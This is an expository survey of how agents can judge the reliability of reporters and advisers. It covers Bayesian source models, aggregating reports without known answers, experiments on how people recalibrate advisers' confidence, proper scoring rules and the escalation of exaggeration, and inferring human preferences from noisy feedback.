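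When an agent judges reporters by the claims they endorse, its judgment is only as reliable as its own opinions about those claims. Suppose the agent gives each of 50 claims a probability of 0.2, but half of them are true. A reporter who is right 90% of the time will endorse about 25. The agent expected 13 endorsements from a calibrated reporter and 22 from one who is right only 60% of the time, so it ends up with odds of about 120 to 1 that this reporter is right only 60% of the time. It then discounts the reports that could have corrected its opinions. If it had allowed for a shared error in its opinions about the 50 claims, it would have learned less about the reporter but could have avoided this mistake.

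Christoph Merdes, Momme von Sydow and Ulrike Hahn compared models of this kind in *Formal models of source reliability* (2021), using simulations and conceptual arguments. They found surprising similarities and important differences between the models, and concluded that major questions about how people should treat sources remain unresolved. One model, by Erik Olsson, lets a source's accuracy lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the source can be worse than chance. This is more realistic than assuming that a source at worst answers at random, but it can prevent the agent from ever learning the truth.

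Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, analyse deliberate deception, in which a sender who wants people to act wrongly imitates the messages an honest sender would send if the facts were different. Suppose an honest sender supports the truth in 90% of messages and a hostile one supports the falsehood in 90%. If 90% of a long series of messages support a claim, then either the claim is true and the sender is honest, or the claim is false and the sender is hostile. More messages can't separate these explanations. A listener who began at even odds on the claim ends up giving it the same probability they initially gave to the sender being honest, whether that was 80% or 30%.

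### Why more reports may not bring agreement

Acemoglu and colleagues show that disagreement can last even when the sender isn't hostile and people have only slight doubts about the source. In their basic example, two people see the same signals about which of two states is true. Here the states are "the claim is true" and "the claim is false", and each signal is a report for or against it. The reports are independent given the truth.

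In the standard model, both listeners are certain how accurate the reports are. If they know that 70% of reports will favour the claim if it is true and 30% if it is false, a long enough series will make both of them certain of the same answer. Acemoglu and colleagues replace this certainty with full support, which means that each listener considers every share possible, whether the claim is true or false, though some shares may be very improbable. After a very long series, a listener knows the share of reports that favour the claim, and their odds settle at

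final odds = prior odds × f(share if true) ÷ f(share if false)

where f is the probability density that the listener gave to that share in advance. Further reports only measure the share more precisely. Under full support neither density is zero, so the ratio is finite and the listener never becomes certain. Two listeners with different priors or different densities will generally end with different opinions about the claim, although they will agree on what share of the next reports will favour it.

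This may matter even when the listeners are almost certain how accurate the reports are. To test that, suppose one listener starts at 33% for the claim and is 99% sure that the reports are right 70% of the time, give or take one percentage point. The other starts at 67% and is 99% sure that they are right 75% of the time, with the same margin. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the reports are uninformative and any share is equally likely. The table shows where their opinions settle.

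| Share of reports favouring the claim | Listener who expects 70% accuracy | Listener who expects 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 99.99% |
| 70% | 99.96% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 30% | 0.01% | 67% |
| 25% | 33% | 0.04% |

When 70% of the reports favour the claim, the first listener sees what they expected and becomes almost certain. For the second listener, 70% falls outside both expected ranges, so the source seems uninformative and they keep their prior. Whatever share of the reports favours the claim, the two listeners' final beliefs differ by at least 33 percentage points. Before hearing any reports, each is 99% sure that they will learn the truth and equally sure that the other won't.

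The disagreement does not shrink when Acemoglu and colleagues let the 1% doubt, the margins and the difference between the two expected accuracies all shrink towards zero, keeping the margins narrower than the difference. They prove that for every standard model, some vanishingly small uncertainty leaves a substantial disagreement.

The first listener is convinced by 70% in favour but not by 75%, which may seem odd. The paper defends such reversals with the example of a university president who has heard that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles there would impress her, but 2,000 would make her doubt that description of the journal. Disagreement can also last without such reversals. The paper constructs examples in which more favourable reports never lower a listener's probability, although in these examples each listener expects the disagreement only if one of the two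 states is true.

Not every small doubt has this effect. In a smoother version of the example, the result depends on the tails of each listener's density, meaning how quickly it falls at shares far from the expected one. Suppose both listeners start at even odds, and one expects the reports to be right 60% of the time and the other 80%. They then see that 60% of the reports favour the claim. The second listener expected 80% to favour it if it is true and 20% if it is false, so the observed share is 20 points from the first figure and 40 from the second.

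With a thin-tailed density such as a bell curve, the second distance is far less probable than the first. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the odds in favour of the claim are about 400 to 1. If it is 5 points, they are more than 10 billion to 1. So the second listener agrees with the first, and agrees more firmly if they were surer of their expectation.

If a fat-tailed density falls with the square of the distance, doubling the distance only divides the density by four. The second listener therefore ends with odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%, while the first is almost certain. Narrowing the density around the expected accuracy doesn't help, because it lowers the density at both distances by the same factor. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that fat tails often arise when someone is unsure how uncertain to be. For example, a listener who uses a bell curve but doesn't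 know its standard deviation can end up with a fat-tailed t-distribution. An agent that is unsure how far to trust its own model of a reporter may well have fat tails for the same reason.

The practical effect depends on how far apart the listeners' expectations are. With the same fat tails but expected accuracies of 70% and 75%, the second listener would end at 98.8%, about one point from the first. The large, persistent gaps in the table come from densities with sharp edges, which few people are likely to have. People can also move closer together for a while before they diverge. In one of the paper's calculations, two people start at 33% and 67% and know the accuracy to about the third decimal place. Their expected disagreement first falls, then starts to grow rapidly after about 30 observations and eventually approaches 56 points.

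An observer who sees only what people do with the reports may learn even less. In *Learning About Informativeness* (Huang, 2024), investors decide one after another whether to invest, and each sees all earlier decisions and a private signal from the same source. If the source is useful, its signals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for a good investment and −1 for a bad one. If it is useless, the bell curve is centred on 0 either way. When the useless source's signals have a standard deviation above 1, extreme signals keep breaking any consensus, and the observer can tell from the endless reversals that the source is useless. When the standard deviation is below 1, the investors eventually settle on one choice with either kind of source, so the observer can't be sure whether the source is useful.

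### Test questions

To tell the reporter models apart, an agent needs information that the models predict differently. The simplest way to get it is to include questions whose answers the agent already knows. In the opening example, a calibrated reporter would typically get 18 of 20 test questions right, which favours the calibrated model by 92 to 1. A reporter who is right 60% of the time would typically get 12 right, which favours the "60%" model by about 500 to 1. The agent can then interpret the other reports, including those on questions that nobody will ever settle.

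This assumes that the reporter is equally accurate on the test questions and the real ones. Questions with known answers tend to be easier, since someone has already answered them. If a reporter who is right on 60% of the real questions gets 17 of the 20 test questions right, the result favours the calibrated model by 15 to 1. Reporters may also take more care if they can tell which questions are tests, so the agent should hide the test questions among the real ones and match their subject and difficulty as closely as it can.

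### Learning from agreement among reporters

With several reporters and no known answers, the agent can estimate the true answers and each reporter's accuracy together. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene introduced the standard method in 1979, using anaesthetists' judgements of patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic as their example. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's choice on each question. It then estimates each reporter's error rates as if those guesses were right, uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of every answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

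A case with three reporters shows where the information comes from. Let p be a reporter's accuracy and d = 2p − 1, so that d is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If two reporters' errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = d₁ × d₂

Suppose the first and second reporters agree on 66% of questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. The products d₁d₂, d₁d₃ and d₂d₃ are then 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives d₁² = 0.64, so d₁ is 0.8 and the first reporter is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for the second and 60% for the third. If all three said "90%" every time, the agent can now tell that only the first is calibrated.

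With only two reporters, the method can't determine how accurate each one is. They could agree on 66% of questions if one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, or if each is right 78% of the time. With three reporters, the agreement rates still don't determine the sign of d₁, which could be −0.8 instead of 0.8. Reporters who are right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would agree exactly as often as these three do, so the agent has to assume that most reporters do better than chance.

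The assumption of independent errors is more dangerous. Suppose the second and third reporters are each right 60% of the time but always give the same answer because they use the same website. The first is right 90% of the time, independently of them. The first then agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, while the other two agree on every question. The formula therefore gives an accuracy of 100% for the pair and only 58% for the first reporter. With more reporters, an agent may notice that two of them agree more often than their agreement with everyone else would predict, but it can't detect an error that all of them share.

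The method also needs many questions. With 100 questions, the standard error of the 54% agreement rate is 5 percentage points, so the agent couldn't distinguish it from the 50% expected from guessing. The calculation also divides by the difference between these two rates, which is small and uncertain.

Michael Lee and Irina Danileiko applied a similar idea to stated probabilities in *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates* (2014). They asked people to estimate, for example, what percentage of the world's population speaks English as a first language, or the probability that a football team leading 1–0 at half-time will win. Their model treats each person's answer as a distorted, noisy version of the correct number, and it estimates everyone's calibration and expertise together with the correct numbers. Without using any true answers, it produced more accurate estimates than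 the mean or median of people's answers. The scaling problem at the end of the previous section also applies to such models, so any correction for an exaggeration that everyone shares has to come from the model's prior for how people distort probabilities.

### Asking people about other people's answers

An agent can get more information from each person by also asking them to predict what others will say. The agent can check these predictions at once, even if it never learns the answer to the original question.

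Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method published in 2004, uses such predictions. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If people share a prior and treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, anyone who holds an opinion will expect others to underestimate how common it is. Answering honestly is then the best strategy, as long as everyone else is honest and the group is large. The method can discourage someone from saying "90%" while believing 60%, but a person who believes 90% and is right 60% of the time will still say "90%".

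A later method by Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) tries to find the correct answer. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes. The people who say yes predict on average that 83% will do so. Those who say no know that "yes" is a common mistake, and predict that 71% will say it. The average prediction across both groups is 78%, so "no" is more popular than people expected. The method picks this "surprisingly popular" answer, which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

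To see why this works, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were Pennsylvania's capital and 60% would if it weren't. Anyone who is unsure predicts a figure between 60% and 90%. The actual share of yes answers must therefore be below the average prediction if Philadelphia is not the capital, and above it if it is. The argument holds only if people have a good idea of how others would answer in each case. If people who know that Harrisburg is the capital assume that everyone else knows too, they will predict few yes answers, and the method can fail.

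*Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2022) uses similar predictions to estimate a prior that the reporters share. This addresses a problem from the previous section, where extremising an average away from 50% moved it in the wrong direction because the prior was far from 50%. Each person gives a probability for a claim and predicts the average probability that others will give. Someone with no private information gives the shared prior for both, because the others' private evidence could point either way. Someone with evidence for the claim gives a probability above the prior and expects the others' average to be above it too, but by less. So if the agent plots each person's prediction of the others' average against that person's own forecast, the fitted line should cross the diagonal at the shared prior.

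Suppose the fitted line is

prediction of others' average = 0.42 + 0.4 × own forecast

A person who says 90% then predicts an average of 78%, and a person who says 40% predicts 58%. The two numbers are equal at 0.42/(1 − 0.4) = 0.70, so the estimated prior is 70%. The agent then moves the average forecast away from this prior on the log-odds scale:

corrected log-odds = average's log-odds + γ × (average's log-odds − prior's log-odds)

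If the average forecast is 60%, the private evidence must on the whole have counted against the claim, even though the average is above 50%. With γ = 2, the corrected probability is 38%. Extremising away from 50% by the same amount would instead give 77%.

Peker and Wilkening tested this on 910 tasks about science, American state capitals, the NFL draft and the prices of artworks, with about 80 to 100 people in each. They compared the direction of the correction with the right answer.

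| Statements | Moved the right way by extremising from 50% | Moved the right way by extremising from the estimated prior |
|---|---|---|
| 437 true | 416 | 270 |
| 473 false | 210 | 433 |
| All 910 | 626 (69%) | 703 (77%) |

The new method corrects the averages for many false statements that people tended to believe, but it also moves the averages for 167 true statements towards "false", compared with 21 for the old method, extremising from 50%. Its advantage therefore depends on the mix of statements. If these success rates held elsewhere, extremising from 50% would move more averages the right way whenever more than about 59% of the statements were true. With γ at 2 or 2.5, though, the new method's probabilities were close to the actual frequencies in most ranges, while extremising from 50% usually overestimated how likely statements were to be true.

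The method assumes two possible states, a shared prior, honest reports, and private evidence that is independent given the state. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, the 2024 version of the paper, examines what happens when these assumptions fail. With more than two states, the line can cross the diagonal more than once, or the correction can go in the wrong direction if a person's evidence reveals a lot about what others believe but little about the event. In two of the science tasks, nearly everyone knew the answer, and the estimated prior fell outside the range from 0 to 1. According to earlier work that the paper cites, the crossing point survives miscalibrated forecasts if all the reporters know about the miscalibration. This condition is demanding because overconfident people usually don't know they are overconfident.

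People's predictions about each other also don't determine how far to move the average. The best value of γ depends on how much the reporters collectively know, which the agent can't observe. For their comparison with other methods, Peker and Wilkening took a range of γ values from Baron and colleagues' work on forecasting tournaments, where the outcomes were known.

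## How people handle miscalibrated advisers, and how advisers respond

Correcting an adviser's confidence as the theory prescribes takes a record of past advice, a calibration curve and some arithmetic, but a person listening to a doctor or a colleague usually has only a memory of how earlier advice turned out. Psychologists have tested whether people can make the correction from such experience, with mixed results. They have also found that advisers can benefit from exaggerating, which gives them a reason to offset any correction they notice.

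### Choosing between two advisers

Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, showed 60 people two fictional advisers playing a guessing game. In each of 120 rounds, a certain kind of cartoon alien appeared in the left or right picture. Each adviser marked a side and a degree of confidence on a sliding scale, and then the participant saw the correct answer. Every 30 rounds, a summary showed how often each adviser had been correct and how confident they had been on average. The participant then placed 60 bets on new rounds without seeing the pictures. The advisers disagreed in every one, so each bet required choosing which adviser to believe. Each participant did this twice, with a different pair of advisers each time.

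Suppose a calibrated adviser says 75%, and an adviser who always understates by 15 points says 65%. The second adviser's corrected confidence is 80%, so the participant should bet on that adviser's answer. Stanciu and Fiser predicted that people would follow the adviser with the higher corrected confidence. For each pair of advisers, the table compares the advantage one adviser deserved, in points of stated confidence, with the advantage people gave.

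| Pair of advisers | Deserved head start | Head start people gave |
|---|---|---|
| Equally confident, one more accurate | 15 for the more accurate | 13 |
| Equally accurate, one underconfident and one calibrated | 15 for the underconfident | −4 |
| Equally accurate, one overconfident and one calibrated | 15 for the calibrated | 0 |

The prediction failed for both pairs of equally accurate advisers. People even slightly favored the calibrated adviser over the underconfident one, when they should have favored the underconfident one. They were able to correct by about this much, since they made most of the same 15-point correction when the advisers differed in accuracy. They seem to have learned which adviser was right more often without comparing that with how confident each had been.

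Calibration did matter somewhat, since the more confident adviser had extra influence when calibrated but not when overconfident. For future work, 77% of people preferred the calibrated adviser to the underconfident one. 60% preferred the overconfident adviser to the calibrated one, but that majority could be due to chance. Stanciu and Fiser are cautious about this pattern because people varied widely in how they treated the overconfident adviser, and the average of zero extra influence hides those differences.

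The participants also stated their own confidence in each bet, and it followed the confidence of the adviser they had chosen, almost regardless of what the other adviser said. If two calibrated advisers with independent evidence disagree, one at 90% and the other at 80%, the odds for the more confident adviser's answer are 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. Someone who ignores the less confident adviser would say 90%. Stanciu and Fiser point out that this habit could amplify overconfidence as advice passes from person to person.

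### Learning to read a machine's confidence

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, got a much better result with a simulated AI system. They gave 200 people 50 trials each. In each trial, coloured dots moved on a screen for one second, then the AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. Every colour in fact had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

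The machine was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence meant something different in each of four groups. The table shows the machine's typical confidence and how often participants judged it correctly in the first and last ten trials.

| Machine's scale | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
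| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Some of this improvement came from learning to pay attention to the confidence reports, since accuracy rose in the standard group too. But people also learned to correct for miscalibration. Someone who took the overconfident machine's reports literally, trusting every answer above 50%, would have judged its answers correctly about 75% of the time, while participants reached 87%. They accepted 62% of this machine's wrong answers at first and only 19% by the end.

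The reversed scale was much harder. In that group, 44% of participants were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. A Bayesian agent that knows the scale is reversed loses no information, but these participants had to discover the reversal and give up a strong expectation that high confidence means high accuracy.

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers assume that each person uses a linear-in-log-odds curve to convert the machine's stated confidence into an expected accuracy, and adjusts the curve after every trial. The curve's intercept, b, represents baseline trust in the machine, and its slope, w, represents sensitivity to the stated confidence. The person computes an error by subtracting the expected accuracy from 1 if the machine was right, or from 0 if it was wrong. They then add a fraction of this error to b, and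 that fraction is called the learning rate. They also multiply another fraction of the error by the log-odds of the stated confidence and add the result to w. A report of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it doesn't change w.

The model's estimates of people's starting values average 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. Someone with these values who hears "90%" expects the machine to be right 89% of the time. If the machine is wrong, the error is −0.89. With both learning rates at 0.2, b then falls to 0.42 and w to 0.30, and the person now reads "90%" as 75%. A Bayesian agent would keep a distribution over possible curves and adjust less as it saw more outcomes, whereas this learner keeps a single curve and its learning rates stay constant.

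The model lets people learn at different rates from right and wrong answers, and it matched 75% of their individual judgements. In the overconfident group, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9. By the end, these participants would accept an answer once the machine was about 66% confident, though the best cut-off was about 75%. In the reversed group, those who learned the scale ended with a w of −2.15, and those who didn't ended at 0.01. The non-learners had come to treat the machine's confidence as meaningless. This is safer than continuing to trust high confidence, but it discards a very good clue.

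The clue was much better than what most human advisers provide. The settings imply that even the standard machine was right about 96% of the time when it reported 60% confidence, so it was not calibrated in the usual sense. A participant who found the right cut-off could correctly judge whether its answers were right or wrong 97% of the time. By contrast, the quiz reporter in the first section was only slightly more accurate at "90%" than at "50%", and a person would need far more than 50 trials to learn that pattern from experience.

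### Why the results differ

Li and Steyvers told people after every judgement whether it was right, while Stanciu and Fiser's participants saw results only while watching, not while betting. But this difference in feedback probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence, and then made a final decision. Each person worked with seven advisers for 54 trials each and saw the right answer after every trial. Two of the advisers were as accurate as the participant, but one stated a confidence 20 points higher on average and the other 20 points lower.

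People rescaled these advisers' confidence, but much less than a Bayesian would have. In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues described each adviser's accuracy and confidence to the participants in advance, and the errors persisted, so ignorance of the bias can't be the main problem. People had trouble using what they knew about an adviser in general to correct for the bias on a particular trial, and they gave their own judgement too much weight.

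The number of advisers doesn't fully explain the difference either, since Zonca and colleagues' participants dealt with one at a time. The difference more likely comes from what people had to do with the corrected number. Li and Steyvers' participants only had to decide whether the machine's confidence was high enough to accept its answer. In the other experiments, people had to weigh the corrected number against another adviser's confidence or their own opinion. Perhaps people can learn what a number from a familiar source means, but struggle to combine it with other information. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the features one at a time.

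Shlomi and Wallsten (2010) reported a more favourable result. Their participants were sensitive to miscalibration in advisers' probabilities and could correct for it in their heads. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that people can detect an adviser's calibration even without feedback, if the adviser's judgements are independent of their own. People can use their own confident judgements in place of the right answers, much like the agent in the previous section that already had an opinion about the claim.

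People may also start out too trusting. In *Unrealistic optimism in advice taking*, participants watched advisers predict how a stock would perform, and some of the advisers performed at or below chance. Despite repeated feedback, participants overrated the advisers and bet on their predictions more than the results justified. The paper attributes this partly to optimistic initial expectations. Li and Steyvers' participants also started out optimistic, since the model estimates that they initially gave the machine a 65% chance of being right when it reported only 50% confidence.

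### When overconfidence pays

An adviser can gain influence by exaggerating their confidence if listeners correct for it only partly or not at all. Whether this works depends mostly on what listeners know about the adviser's past results.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, found that errors hurt the credibility of confident witnesses more than that of hesitant ones. In one experiment, as described by the British Psychological Society, people read testimony from two witnesses to a car accident and found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney interpret such results to mean that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about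 the witness's calibration.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when people lack that evidence or must give something up to get it. They asked 377 people to estimate strangers' weights from five photographs, with a chance of a prize for accuracy. After a first estimate, each person received advice from a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either always right or always wrong. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the advice had been, some could find out by giving up a lottery ticket, and others never found out. The table shows how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice, where 0 means no change and 1 means adopting it completely.

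| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| One lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, people followed accurate advisers much more than inaccurate ones, and the difference between confident and unconfident advisers was small enough to be chance. People also rated the advisers' credibility on a five-point scale, and gave advisers who were always wrong 2.4 if they were confident and 3.0 if they weren't. Without feedback, confidence had a large effect on how far people moved toward the advice, and accuracy had none.

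Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When people had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, but only 35% of those with a confident one did. An adviser who exaggerates is therefore less likely to be found out, at least by listeners who have to give something up for feedback.

These are extreme cases, since few real advisers are wrong five times in a row at 95% confidence. Listeners can prefer an adviser who exaggerates more mildly, even when they see the results. Sah and colleagues discuss a 2004 experiment by Price and Stone in which two advisers always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall, and were right 18 times out of 24. One always stated a confidence 15 points higher than the other's, and people preferred that adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that people judged each prediction separately. On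 the 18 correct predictions, the exaggerator's number was closer to what happened, so the exaggerator looked better three times out of four.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Paying a reporter by how close the stated probability comes to the outcome repeats this mistake, because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A reporter who thinks the claim is 75% likely to be true expects a penalty of 0.375 for saying "75%", but only 0.25 for saying "100%".

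Under a proper scoring rule, reporters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score has this property because it squares the distance. If a reporter believes q and says r, their expected score is

q × (1 − r)² + (1 − q) × r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it reaches its best possible value, zero, when r equals q. Like the truth serum in the previous section, a proper rule makes reporters honest but not calibrated, although an overconfident reporter may learn from repeated bad scores to be less sure.

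The incentive changes if the reporter's score depends on the corrected number instead of the stated one. Suppose the agent halves the log-odds of every report, so that it reads "90%" as 75%, and pays the reporter $100 × (1 − Brier score). A reporter who believes 90% can get the agent to use 90% by saying "98.8%", which doubles the log-odds. The table gives this reporter's expected payment for each report.

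| Report | Payment based on the stated number | Payment based on the corrected number |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $91.00 | $88.75 |
| 98.8% | $90.23 | $91.00 |

Paying the reporter based on the corrected number therefore rewards them for cancelling the correction. If claims like this one are true 75% of the time, the agent's probability was right until the reporter adapted. The same incentive can exist without payment. A doctor who believes the probability is 90%, and wants the patient's family to act on that number, has reason to say "98.8%" if the family discounts what doctors say.

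### The escalator

The agent will eventually notice that claims reported at "98.8%" are true only 75% of the time, and will correct them more strongly. If the reporter adapts again, the exaggeration and the correction both escalate. Leonard Savage warned of this in 1971, calling it the "escalator to perdition" in a passage that Clemen and Lichtendahl quote. In each round of the example, the agent halves its slope (the number by which it multiplies the stated log-odds), and the reporter squares the stated odds to compensate.

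| Agent's slope | Odds the reporter states | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 6,561 to 1 | 99.98% |
| 0.125 | 43 million to 1 | 99.999998% |

The reporter's belief stays at 90%, and claims like these are true 75% of the time. After each step up, the agent reads the report as 90% until it has seen enough outcomes to correct the report again.

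The escalation also makes rounding more harmful. Once the agent's slope is 0.25, a reporter who rounds to whole percentages says "100%" whether they believe 80% or 90%.

There is some evidence that advisers adapt to their audience. *Do we advise as one likes?* found that advisers were more likely to change their judgement when the person they were advising disagreed, even when that person was wrong and less confident than they were. This does not show that advisers raise their confidence to overcome disagreement. The step-by-step escalation in the table is a worst case, because it assumes that the reporter knows the agent's curve and never learns from their own record.

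Clemen and Lichtendahl reply that most experts would rather be calibrated. This is reasonable for experts who would accept that their "90%" has meant 75%, but weaker for those who think the correction is a mistake. They can want to be calibrated and still believe that 90% is right, so reporting a higher number looks to them like a way to keep the listener from being misled.

### When a correction can last

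A correction is safest when the reporter has nothing to gain from changing what the agent believes. Han and Budescu describe how users of forecasts, or intermediaries such as decision analysts, can recalibrate them without involving the forecaster. For example, an investor can quietly discount a financial adviser's optimism. As long as the adviser doesn't know about the discount or doesn't mind it, the adviser's numbers mean the same thing as before.

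If the reporter does know about the correction, the agent can pay for the stated number under a proper scoring rule and use the corrected number only for its own decisions. The payment then has to outweigh whatever the reporter gains from influencing those decisions, and the Brier score is a weak deterrent. In the example, raising "90%" to "98.8%" costs the reporter an expected 77 cents out of $100, and raising it to "100%" costs only $1. A logarithmic score, which penalises the reporter by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, is also proper, and its expected penalty for exaggeration has no upper limit. Each further step of exaggeration adds more to the expected penalty than the one before, so at some point another step isn't worth it. Once the reporter settles on a fixed exaggeration, the agent can learn the new curve, and no information is lost as long as different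 beliefs still produce different numbers.

The agent could also show reporters their own record. A reporter who accepts that their "90%" claims come true 75% of the time has no reason to fight the correction. But they may start saying "75%" instead, and the agent then has to drop the correction at the same time.

A coarser scale can help when the reporter still wants to push the agent's opinion up. Suppose the agent halves the log-odds as before, and reporters believe either 80% or 90%. The agent reads "80%" as 67% and "90%" as 75%. A reporter who believes 80% would rather have the agent at 75% than at 67%, so they say "90%", and the agent can't tell the two beliefs apart. If reporters instead believe either 60% or 90%, the agent reads the reports as 55% and 75%. A reporter who believes 60% prefers 55% to 75%, so they have no reason to exaggerate. If the scale offers only "60%" and "90%",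 the correction is stable for these two beliefs, but a reporter who believes 80% can't say so.

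## Inferring people's goals from feedback of uncertain reliability

Some computer systems have to work out what a person wants before they can help. A car might learn its owner's preferred driving style by watching them drive, and companies train language models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Here the system is the agent and the person is the reporter. The person's actions, ratings and comparisons are evidence about their goals, but people make mistakes, give in to temptation and misjudge what they see. To interpret the feedback, the agent needs a human model, a hypothesis about how people's behaviour depends on what they want.

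### Noisy rationality

The most common human model assumes that people usually choose the option they value more, but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Researchers call this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × value), so for two options

log-odds of choosing A over B = β × (value of A − value of B)

The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the better one. If A is worth 2.20 units more than B, a person with β = 1 chooses A 90% of the time, and one with β = 0.39 chooses it 70% of the time.

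Choices reveal only the product of β and the value difference. A person who chooses A 70% of the time may be choosing carefully with a weak preference or carelessly with a strong one. Direct preference optimization, a common way to train language models on comparisons, assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

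### What a stated confidence could add

Suppose a person chooses flat A over flat B and says they are 90% sure that it is the better one for them. The simplest approach is to take the report literally and put 90% into the formula as the probability of choosing A. With β = 1, this gives a value difference of 2.20, the log-odds of 90%. But suppose that when this person says "90%", they make the same choice only 70% of the time if asked again. The value difference is then 0.85, so the literal reading overstates the preference by a factor of 2.6. If £100 a month is worth one unit of value to this person, the literal reading implies that they would still want flat A if its rent rose by £200 a month. In fact, they would switch to flat B once the rise exceeded £85.

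An agent can instead treat the report as an observation, as it would for a claim of fact. Suppose the agent is sure that the person prefers A, but thinks the difference is equally likely to be 0.85 (a weak preference) or 2.20 (a strong one). It also believes that after choosing A, this person says "90%" in 60% of cases if the preference is weak and in 80% if it is strong. If the person chooses A and says "90%", the probability of that choice and report together is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 under the weak preference and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the strong one. The probability of the strong preference rises to 63%, and the expected difference is 1.70. The choice alone would have raised that probability to 56%, so this person's stated confidence adds little.

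People can also be certain of a weak preference. Someone may be certain that they would rather pay £500 than £501 for the same flat, and the formula would turn that certainty into an enormous difference in value.

The greater difficulty is finding out how often this person says "90%" when the preference is weak. We can check a rain forecast against the weather, but no outcome shows whether flat A was better for this person. Asking again measures only consistency, and people can repeat a mistake. Asking a year later whether they are happy there only produces another report.

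Experimenters have the same problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made choices, such as how much money to give away, and then said how certain they were that each choice was best given their own preferences. Most of the choices were partly subjective, so the researchers could not pay for accurate answers. They could pay a bonus for correctly guessing what other participants chose, since they could check those guesses.

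### Why behaviour alone can't reveal goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that if nobody can check a person's goals directly, an agent can't learn both the goals and the person's biases by watching them, however long it watches. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

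Suppose a person eats dessert every evening. Each row of the table explains this, and can explain everything else they do equally well.

| What the person values | How they act on it |
|---|---|
| Mostly health, and dessert a little | Plans sensibly but gives in to temptation |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits, whatever they value |
| Each thing they do, as they do it | Always takes the most valued action |
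| Avoiding each thing they do | Always takes the least valued action |

The observed behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because for every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and still produces that behaviour. Whatever the agent does, there is also some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

This kind of ambiguity is often harmless in science. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, notes that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. But an agent deciding whether to buy more dessert needs to know which row of the table is right.

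Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out those in the last three rows of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation must be able to generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The explanations in the last three rows add only a few instructions to such a description, so they are nearly as short as possible.

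The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. It would have to include, for example, that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture, and support it by pointing out that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what counts as irrational.

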